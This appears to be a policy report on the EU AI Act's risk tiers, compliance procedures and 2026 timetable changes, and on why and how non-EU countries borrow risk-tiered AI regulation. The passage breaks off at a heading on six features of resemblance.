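# Adopting the EU's risk-tiered AI regulation in non-EU countries: policy transfer, credibility and digital sovereignty

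## What is in the EU's AI Act, and what does borrowing it mean?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sorts uses of AI into classes by the harm they could do, bans the most harmful, and imposes duties on the rest according to their risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU opted for binding rules while regulators elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

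The Act binds any provider (the organisation that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also binds providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their own work) outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. The Act does not oblige any foreign government to pass a similar law, but some have done so. Others have drafted one and shelved it, or rejected the idea. The regime they are copying or rejecting is fairly intricate, and much of it lies outside the text of the Act.

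### Four tiers, and two ways into the high-risk one

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Companies do not have to calculate it. A company mostly finds its tier by looking up its system's purpose in lists that the legislators wrote in advance, and the technology matters much less. For example, a language model that drafts advertising copy is subject to light duties, but the same model inside a tool that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system.

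The top tier consists of prohibited practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine. The standard example is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

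High-risk systems come next, and they may go on sale only if they meet a long list of requirements. Software that sorts CVs for recruiters is one of the Commission's examples. The tier below carries duties to inform. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into the minimal-risk tier, which has no specific requirements. All providers and deployers do have a general duty to support AI literacy among staff, but the EU softened it in 2026 and it no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

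Most of the Act's detail concerns the high-risk tier, which a system can enter in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists existing EU safety laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product already has to be checked by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system with one of these uses can be high-risk even if no product safety law covers it.

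Any parliament could copy Annex III into a bill, because it is a list of uses. But Annex I depends on decades of European product legislation, and a country without equivalents would be copying references to laws it does not have.

### A CV-screening tool from design to market

A company that wants to sell a tool for scoring and ranking job applicants by their CVs starts by classifying it. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the Commission's draft guidelines explicitly mention CV screening, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance explains that these systems are included because they may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

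Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk because they do not materially influence a decision. Our company will not qualify, for two reasons. In a worked example of a job-matching tool, the European Commission rules out the exemption because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach an employer. The exemption also never covers a listed system that profiles individuals, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems*, and scoring applicants on their personal data is hard to describe as anything but profiling. A provider that does qualify must still write down its reasoning and register the system.

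Once the tool is classified, the company has to set up a risk management process that runs for the tool's whole life. The company identifies what could go wrong (the tool might mark people down for career gaps, which would penalise parents and people who have been ill), takes measures against it, tests whether they work, and repeats these steps as new evidence comes in.

The data sets used for training, validation and testing must also be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must examine them for bias. It cannot easily check whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to one, and European data protection law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a, which the EU added in 2026, lets the company process such sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data,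 would not suffice. The company must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

The company also draws up technical documentation, detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the tool complies, and builds in automatic logging. It gives employers instructions that state what the tool can and cannot do. Human oversight is partly a design requirement, since a recruiter must be able to understand the ranking well enough to distrust it, and to override it. The tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures that state who is responsible for what.

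Before the tool goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out a procedure of internal control, in which the provider does this check itself, without an independent examiner. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool and plans to monitor it as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, and enters the tool in a public EU database.

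So nobody outside the company has to check the tool before the first employer uses it. That employer, as deployer, has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell workers and applicants that it is in use. The provider has to keep collecting evidence on how the tool performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool would probably count. If the provider changes the tool substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

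The employment rules therefore take little work to administer before a system is sold, but much more afterwards. A country that copies them needs officials who can read a provider's file and check whether it is true, but it doesn't need a laboratory for testing recruitment software.

### The bodies that make the rules work

In the EU, those officials work for market surveillance authorities. Each member state designates at least one authority, which can demand documents, investigate, order a provider to withdraw or recall a system, and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of the high-risk rules, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices. For large companies, the limit is whichever figure is higher.

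Where the Act does require an outside assessment, it is done by a notified body, which is a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has vetted and reported to the Commission. Notified bodies mainly assess AI in regulated products and some biometric systems. Many already certify medical devices or machinery. The EU is letting existing bodies assess AI under certain conditions while they apply for designation under the Act, and they must apply by 28 January 2028. A country with no such industry would have to create one, accept foreign certificates, or drop the requirement.

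The standards bodies are easy to overlook because the Act hardly describes what they do. Since 1985 EU product law has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, the Commission requests a standard, the organisations write it, and the Commission reviews it. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance some other way.

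The AI Act follows this model. It requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no numerical threshold or method for setting one. Standards are supposed to supply these details, so a government that translates only the Act's articles copies the requirements without most of the detail on how to meet them.

Finally, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Providers of these models have duties separate from the tiers. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Since 2026 the Office has also had exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose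 model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under the European Union's amending regulation, it can inspect premises and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The Commission has begun to question the largest developers, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

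The AI Office pools expertise for 27 countries. A country that borrows the Act has to find the same expertise in its own administration or leave general-purpose models out of its law.

### The amended timetable and the missing standards

The EU itself was not ready to apply the high-risk duties on time. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Much published guidance still gives the old dates.

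| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, governance and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duties to inform |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of AI output by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
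| 2 August 2027 | Every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision and adjusted rules for a limited time |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Our CV-screening company could therefore sell its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

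Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the amendment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives 29 May 2026. The dates to use are those in the Official Journal: Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the amendment was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release also reports the June vote, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

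According to the preamble, the standards were late, and so were the alternative specifications and guidance that might have stood in for them. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The legislators argued that starting on time would have raised costs more than the original date justified. They kept the tiers and did not argue that the requirements were wrong. They did reduce the scope slightly, by narrowing the definition of a safety component and moving machinery out of the main Annex I regime, so that AI requirements for machines will come through machinery law.

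The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything". The standard had no legal effect until the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal. It then became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

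EN 18286 covers only the quality management system. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* also calls for standards on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which run from risk management and data quality through human oversight to cybersecurity, but none of those had appeared as of October 2026. Our company can now buy an official standard for organising its procedures, but not one that specifies how representative its CVs must be. The process for developing the standards is also in dispute. On 27 November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make it more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

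Any government that copied the Act in 2024 or 2025 was thus copying a design whose central part had not yet run anywhere.

### What it means to borrow a law

Political scientists call this kind of borrowing policy transfer. In the usual definition, from Dolowitz and Marsh's *Learning from abroad* (2000), policymakers in one place or period draw on what they know of the policies, administrative arrangements, institutions or ideas of another when they develop their own. This definition is broad enough to cover both a parliament that enacts a translated text and a ministry that studies the EU's experience and takes away one idea.

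Stone (2003), summarising Dolowitz's work, lists what one country can borrow from another: policies, institutions, ideologies or justifications, attitudes and ideas, and negative lessons. For the AI Act, the policy would be the tiers and the duties attached to them. The institutions would be market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, and the justification would be that AI endangers fundamental rights as well as physical safety. A country can take any of these without the others. It might well take the negative lesson from 2026 that a start date should not be fixed before the standards exist.

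Dolowitz and Marsh also distinguish degrees of transfer. In copying, the borrower takes the text or technique directly. In emulation, it keeps the idea behind a policy but works out its own details, for instance by keeping a high-risk tier but listing different uses in it. Combination mixes elements from several places, such as EU-style risk tiers and an East Asian-style industrial promotion law. Inspiration is the loosest degree, where a foreign example prompts a change but the result may look nothing like it. Stone's *Transfer and translation of policy* (2012) calls it unusual to find legislation copied straightforwardly, which is a reason to be wary when a newspaper reports that a country has "adopted the EU AI Act".

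The other dimension is how freely the borrower chose. Dolowitz and Marsh's range runs from a government looking abroad of its own accord for something that works to a stronger power imposing a policy outright. Most real cases lie in between, where a government acts under a treaty obligation, to satisfy a lender's conditions, or because it fears being left out. Placing a case on this range is hard. Aydin, in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether a policy came with a trade deal or membership negotiations, whether policymakers imitated it without much thought, or whether they studied it and learned.

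Transfers also fail, for three reasons according to Dolowitz and Marsh. The borrower may know too little about how the policy works in its original country, leave out elements that made it work there, or pay too little attention to the differences between the two countries. The second mistake is especially easy to make with the AI Act, because much of what makes it work is in standards, product laws and agencies outside its text.

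A few more terms recur in debates about borrowing the Act. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. It is de facto when companies follow the rules in other markets and de jure when other governments write them into law. Capacity building is outside help, such as training, advice, tools or money, that enables a state to make and enforce rules. A public-private partnership is a lasting arrangement in which a government and companies share the work, cost or risk of a public task. Digital sovereignty here means a state's capacity to decide for itself how digital technology on its territory is built, used and governed, though governments and scholars define the term in very different ways.

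The word "credibility" is used for two relationships that need to be kept separate. Credibility of enforcement is how far the companies and agencies bound by a law expect the state to apply it. Credibility of the reward is how far a government expects the EU to deliver what it promised in return for alignment, above all membership. A candidate country can have either without the other. For example, companies may take its regulator seriously even though it has no real prospect of joining the EU, or it may have a firm accession date but an AI authority with no staff.

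## Why would a country copy a law that does not bind it?

The AI Act does not require governments outside the EU to pass similar laws. Their exporters must follow the Act in their EU business whether or not a copy of it exists at home. Copying the Act also costs money, because a government has to draft the law, staff an authority and deal with companies that object. There are roughly five reasons a government might still do it. It may hope to protect its companies' access to the EU market. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for the same rules at home. Officials may study the Act and conclude that it is good, or they may expect a similar law to improve the country's reputation. Someone with leverage may also press the government to adopt one.

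People often call all of this "the Brussels effect", which hides the differences. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates four channels:

1. Extraterritorial application. The Act itself binds some companies outside the EU. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, points out that this falls mostly on US companies, the leading suppliers of AI models and systems to Europe.
2. Emulation by foreign legislatures. Greenleaf's example is Chile, where the government has proposed an AI bill.
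3. Voluntary adoption by companies, which apply EU rules to their operations worldwide because it suits them.
4. International agreements and technical standards. If EU ideas get into these, they reach national law at one remove.

A foreign government makes a decision only in the second and fourth channels. The other two change what its companies do, which affects what copying the law would cost and achieve. The fourth channel has been fairly narrow so far. Its main product is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven non-member states helped negotiate the convention. Five were Latin American, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

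### One product or two

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe the third channel. In her theory, the EU doesn't have to persuade anyone, because companies spread its rules out of self-interest. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* lists her conditions. The EU needs a large market and the regulatory capacity to design and impose requirements there. The requirements must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too. The target must be inelastic, meaning it can't easily move elsewhere to avoid the rules, and the product must be non-divisible, meaning the company can't easily make separate versions for different markets.

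*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* uses "inelastic" to mean that regulation has little effect on demand for the product, while Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, uses it to mean that producers cannot easily leave the regulated market. Under either definition, the company stays in Europe and pays to comply. "Non-divisible" means that the company cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

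An invented example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose a Colombian company sells its CV-screening tool in the EU and at home, where we assume no AI law applies. Its European sales earn €2 million a year before the €600,000 cost of complying with the Act, so it stays in Europe. In Colombia, it could sell the European version or a simpler one without the logging, bias testing and human oversight controls. The simpler version would save €500 a year per Colombian customer, but the separate code, testing and support needed to run two versions would cost €400,000 a year.

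A company standardises on the EU version of its product when maintaining a second version would cost more than it would save under laxer rules elsewhere. Suppose a simpler version for Colombia would save €500 per customer and cost €400,000 to maintain, so that the company would break even at 800 customers. With 500 customers, the simpler version would save only €250,000, so the company would sell the EU version in Colombia too. With 1,000 customers, it would save €500,000, so the company would sell the simpler version there.

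The €600,000 does not affect whether a company builds a second version for markets outside the EU, because the company pays it either way. A very expensive law can still spread, provided companies want to stay in the EU. But the savings from a second version grow with sales outside Europe, while the cost of building it is mostly fixed. Companies that do most of their business elsewhere should therefore be the least likely to apply the EU rules everywhere, and these may be the companies that matter most to a foreign government.

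The cost of a second version of an AI system depends largely on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. If compliance changes a basic feature of the system, the company has to maintain two sets of technology in parallel, which Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) call "early forking" in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A second version is cheap if compliance only changes something added at the end.

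### Can a company change only the paperwork?

Critics of the Brussels effect theory think most AI compliance is cheap to confine to the EU. Schwab and colleagues report an argument Joel Christoph made in April 2026, which compares AI rules with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law and the best-known case of the Brussels effect. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect, process and store personal data, and then had little reason to run a weaker system for other countries. With AI, a provider can train one model, which is the expensive part, and use it in every market while changing only the documents around it. European customers can get the full risk assessment and others a brief notice.

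In the Colombian example, suppose the two versions differ only in their documents. The second version might then cost €30,000 a year instead of €400,000. The savings would fall too, say to €200 per customer, because the company still builds the same tool. Even so, the break-even point would drop from 800 customers to 150, and many more companies would offer separate versions.

Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda had gone further in October 2025, again as Schwab and colleagues report it. She discussed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can sign voluntarily to show that they meet their duties. She argued that its safety measures act on the model throughout, so customising them for each market would be too expensive and the code becomes the worldwide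 baseline for companies that sign it. For instance, a model trained to refuse to help with biological weapons keeps that training wherever it is used, whereas a filter outside the model is easier to switch off country by country.

The two arguments are mostly compatible, because they concern different parts of the Act. High-risk systems fall somewhere between the two. For the CV tool, the declaration of conformity, the database entry and much of the technical file are paperwork that the company can leave in Europe. Logging and the means to override a ranking are part of the software, so the company would have to remove them deliberately. The Act also requires training data that suit the place where a system will be used, so a tool trained on representative European CVs may comply fully in Europe and still rank Colombians badly when used in Colombia.

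The EU's paperwork can also spread if other regulators accept it. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team at a leading AI lab preparing its first safety report under the code. The team can write the report for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere can also use. A government that asks for the same documents as the EU gets them with almost no extra work, so it has a reason to copy the EU's documentation requirements even if it rejects the risk tiers.

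### What companies have disclosed so far

Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, July 2026) reports that almost half the companies citing the AI Act had no legal obligation to follow it. The article summarises a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of data from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Foundation runs with UNESCO.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) sampled more companies from industries where AI poses greater risks to workers, and selected companies within each industry by market value and number of employees. It aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and added some companies that investors nominated. A language model then filled in a questionnaire for each company from its public reports and policies, recording only what the documents clearly stated. Analysts spot-checked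 at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The final data set covers 2,972 companies.

Of the companies sampled, 13% say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of that group cite the AI Act. Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU. By these percentages, about 386 companies have a framework, 205 cite the Act, and 96 cite it from outside the EU. Those 96 are roughly 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, or about 34 companies, and information technology firms make up nearly 40%.

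The 96 companies are a small group, and it is wrong to describe them as having "no legal obligation" under the Act. The analysis sorted companies by headquarters, but the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, as Hajdari notes later in the article. Many of the 96 probably cite the Act because it binds part of their business, which is Greenleaf's first channel. Demonstrating the third would require evidence that they treat customers outside the EU the same way as customers inside it, and a citation in an annual report doesn't provide that. The sample also leans towards very large companies, which are the most likely to sell in Europe. However, the method misses anything a company does without publishing it, so the true number could be higher.

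In the Foundation's reading, the effect is not yet broad and is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives to align. This is roughly what Bradford's theory would predict at this stage. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same analysis, notes that some US firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Its author expects the AI Act to be different, because separate governance systems for each market would be complex and legally risky.

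Smaller companies in poorer countries may encounter the Act through their customers before they hear from any regulator. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes four ways banks, fintechs and technology companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt can be exposed to it. The Act may apply directly, as it might if a European lender relied on a credit score produced in Lagos. A contract may pass on the Act's duties through audit clauses or supplier questionnaires. Companies may need evidence of good AI governance to win European business, even if no law or contract requires it. And a company's own regulators, investors or parent group may start asking questions. A fraud-detection tool used only inside an African bank may have no connection with the Act.

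Okoro and Radeljić worked from legal texts and business scenarios, so they show how companies can be exposed but not how many are. They found that existing national rules on data protection and banking help companies prepare, but do not determine whether a company counts as a provider or whether its system is high-risk under EU law. A national copy of the Act would not determine this either, though it might create a local supply of lawyers and auditors who know the concepts.

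### From compliant companies to lobbying

Bradford expects company practice to lead to legislation. An exporter that has paid to meet EU standards competes at home with firms that have not, so it lobbies for a law that would impose the same costs on them. In the example, the Colombian company with 500 customers at home would lose nothing from such a law, because it already sells the European version there. The company with 1,000 customers sells the simpler version and would lobby against the law.

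Lobbying therefore depends on the outcome of the divisibility dispute. If companies can comply on paper in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere, they have no stake in seeing the rules spread. The high-risk duties also do not start until December 2027, so few companies have yet paid the full compliance costs that they would want their rivals to share. Siegmann and Anderljung describe a weaker version of the mechanism that does not require lobbying. Once many companies comply anyway, an EU-style law adds less to their burden, so a government faces less resistance to passing one.

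Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) suggests that Europe may not need other countries to copy its law if companies adopt it as their default benchmark. A foreign government might likewise decide that it does not need a law of its own. Its citizens would then get safer products without one, but only for as long as companies chose to supply them. A job applicant whom an AI hiring tool treated unfairly would have no authority to complain to.

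### Why copying the GDPR paid better

Governments had a more concrete reason to copy the GDPR, which restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU. If the European Commission decides that another country protects data adequately, data can flow there without extra safeguards such as special contract clauses. The Commission looks at the country's law and practice as a whole, and the level of protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Such a decision benefits every company in the country that receives European data, including companies that had nothing to do with the reform. Crum cites the wish to keep data flowing as a reason other countries were keen to meet the GDPR's standards.

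The AI Act has no comparable procedure for the Commission to declare a country's AI law adequate and admit its products on that basis. It regulates each product entering the market individually. Even if Colombia copied the whole Act into its own law, the CV-screening company would still have to prepare its European file, sign the EU declaration and register the tool in the EU database.

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a body that tests and certifies products in a non-EU country may do the work of an EU notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A maker of medical AI could then have its product assessed near home, by people who speak its language. In the Act's preamble, the EU's legislators ask the Commission to pursue such agreements.

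This is useful, but it does not depend on copying the EU's law. Under Article 39, the foreign body assesses products against EU requirements, whether or not its home country has an AI law. A country that wants the benefit would do better to invest in a competent testing laboratory than to copy the list of high-risk uses. Article 39 also does not help with most uses on that list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, because providers assess those systems themselves.

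Trade gives a government that has already decided to regulate AI a reason to use EU definitions and categories instead of writing its own. Siegmann and Anderljung think copying is particularly likely in countries that trade a lot with the EU, because incompatible requirements for high-risk systems would create friction. This does not give a country without an AI law a reason to adopt one, since it has no requirements that could be incompatible.

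### Learning, reputation and pressure

When a government has already decided to regulate AI, the simplest explanation for borrowing from the EU is that the EU has done the work. Drafting an AI law from scratch is hard, and the Act offers a tested legal vocabulary for at least part of it, along with a list of uses that Europeans argued over for three years. This fits the first route to copying that Siegmann and Anderljung describe, in which foreign governments may expect an EU-style law to be of high quality and to serve their own aims.

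It is unclear whether governments that copy the EU's law are learning from it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* calls regulatory quality a prerequisite for influence as a model in a field that moves as fast as AI. Governments that borrowed early could judge the quality of the text, but they had no results to study. Those deciding now can learn from the EU's delays, but they will have no evidence before 2028 on whether the rules reduce discrimination in hiring.

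A country may copy the law to improve its reputation. A law with recognisable tiers may signal to investors, donors and trading partners that the country takes AI risks seriously. They will notice the law long before they can tell whether anyone enforces it, so a government with this motive would copy the visible parts and spend little on inspectors. Peru may be an example. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, but that analysts warn it lacks the oversight to make them work. Poor enforcement does not prove that reputation was the motive, since a government can want a working law and fail to fund it.

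Concern for reputation can also discourage a country from copying the law. Many governments now want national AI companies and models trained on their own languages. Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* gives this as one reason why EU influence is weaker in AI than in e-commerce and social media. A government with such ambitions may prefer to be known as a good place to build AI. Some governments would also rather not be seen importing a European law, because critics call the practice regulatory imperialism.

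The last of the five reasons is pressure from the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that the EU might encourage copying through trade rules. Its strongest inducement by far is membership, which it can offer only to a few neighbours. Other countries face weaker inducements, and some are also under pressure from the United States not to copy the law.

### The 2022 forecast and a rival theory

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* noted, while the Act was still a bill, that EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass it quickly. The most detailed forecast came from Siegmann and Anderljung, who tentatively concluded in August 2022 that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected companies to extend EU rules to some high-risk products. By the estimates they used, high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They considered medical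 devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology the best candidates, and credit scoring and government uses less likely because those markets are more regional. They also expected foreign legislatures to adopt some EU-inspired rules, with China more likely to do so than the United States.

Four years later, most of the forecast about companies is still untested, because it concerned high-risk systems, and the duties for those have not begun. The forecast about legislation looks partly right. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have enacted laws with some form of risk classification, so CEPA's count of similar frameworks, which included only Peru and drafts in Canada and Brazil, is now too low. The United States still has no general federal AI law. China still regulates recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI through separate rules, as Thomson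 Reuters Foundation and UNESCO describe, and has no single law like the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that China's existing rules left less room for EU influence.

The EU added general-purpose models to the bill after their forecast. Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on rules for these models. They read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. They looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. As of July 2026, 16 of the 20 had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU obliged model developers to evaluate their models. The topics have therefore spread mostly without binding obligations. They may not have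 come from the EU, since the G7 countries and participants at several safety summits were discussing them at the same time.

Crum thinks the better starting point is "experimentalist governance", a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, rather than Bradford's theory. Experimentalist governance describes jurisdictions that face a common problem, do not know which instruments work, and have no central rule-setter. Each tries its own approach, watches the others, and copies selectively, depending on what seems to work and how similar their circumstances are. Over time their rules may converge, or they may stay different where conditions differ. On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among many, and the EU should expect to copy other jurisdictions as well as be copied. Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, with Bradford's Brussels effect at the end where everyone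 recognises the EU as the rule-setter.

He places AI nearer the other end for three reasons. Privacy law dealt with fairly well-understood harms, whereas the risks of AI are deeply uncertain. Companies need AI regulation to make customers trust their products, so they do not see it merely as a burden. The AI market may also turn out less concentrated than the market for internet platforms. He also finds the Act procedural and open-ended, which suits an experiment better than a finished global standard.

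The point about uncertainty is persuasive, as is the one about the Act's contents, because the Act leaves so much to standards that do not exist yet. The point about trust could support either conclusion, because a company that wants to look trustworthy might well advertise EU compliance everywhere. The point about concentration holds better for AI applications than for the most capable models, which, as Schwab and colleagues note, come mostly from the United States and China.

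The theories also make different predictions about the content of foreign laws. If Bradford is right, these laws should move towards the EU text, and companies should be asking for this. If Crum is right, countries should adopt some parts and leave out others, and the EU should revise its own law in response to foreign ones. The record so far favours Crum on selective borrowing. It is less clear that the EU learns from other countries, since it revised the Act in 2026 because of its own delays and not because of ideas from South Korea or Brazil.

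## Which countries have adopted risk-tiered AI laws?

A government can sort AI by risk without borrowing from the EU. Canada did so with its federal rules on automated decisions, which took effect in April 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act two years later.

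The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, for example on who gets a benefit. Before using such a system, a department must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and publish the result. The tool is a questionnaire that now has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The answers place the system at one of four levels, ranging from level I, where any effects on people are small, brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are very large and permanent.

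The requirements increase with the level. A level I system needs no expert review and can make decisions without human involvement. At level IV, at least two outside experts must review the system, a human must make the final decision, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve the system before it runs.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making closely resembles the EU's AI Act but assigns risk levels differently. A Canadian department calculates a system's level from a score, whereas a provider under the AI Act mostly looks up its product's purpose in a list. The directive also binds only federal bodies, bans nothing outright and has no fines for companies. It predates the AI Act, so a "risk-based" AI policy isn't necessarily a copy of the Act.

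Risk-based AI laws may also draw on sources other than the EU's AI Act. Coringrato (2025), in *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, traces the idea of risk-based AI governance partly to principles issued in 2019 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The US standards agency NIST later published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Coringrato thinks the OECD principles influenced the AI Act too, so two laws may look alike because both drew on those principles.

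### Telling borrowing from coincidence

General language is poor evidence of borrowing because nearly every government uses it. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national AI strategies and found that 68 promoted ethical AI and 71 supported AI research. They also warn, drawing on earlier work on policy convergence, that analysts who ignore the order of events may mistake governments' independent responses to the same problem for outside influence.

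A text that borrows from the AI Act must have been written after a public version of the Act appeared, which means April 2021 at the earliest. There should also be a plausible way for the Act to have influenced it, such as drafters who studied the Act or negotiations in which the EU raised it.

Shared wording is the strongest evidence that a country has borrowed from the EU, especially where the shared detail is arbitrary. Any parliament might decide to regulate AI in hiring, but it is unlikely to choose the same fines as the EU independently. A bill that reached Turkey's parliament in June 2024 set maximum fines of 35 million lira or 7% of turnover for prohibited uses, and 15 million lira or 3% for breaches of other duties. The AI Act has the same figures in euros. The drafters apparently kept the numbers and changed the currency, which reduced the 35 million maximum to about €1 million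 at the exchange rate of the time.

The explanatory notes that often accompany a bill may name the foreign laws its drafters consulted, but they are weaker evidence because a ministry may cite the EU to make its bill look respectable. Drafters' statements are direct but can be self-serving. They are most convincing when people with opposing interests agree, as in Chile, where the bill's critics and the Senate's explanation both trace the bill to the EU.

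Canada's 2022 bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, probably drew on both the EU's Act and earlier Canadian policy. Coringrato describes it as drawing directly on the EU's Act, and the uses it singled out, such as employment and biometrics, overlap with the EU's list. But Canada's 2019 directive already graded systems by "impact", and the bill called the systems it regulated "high-impact".

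### Six features to look for

Whatever its origin, a law's resemblance to the AI Act can be measured by six features:

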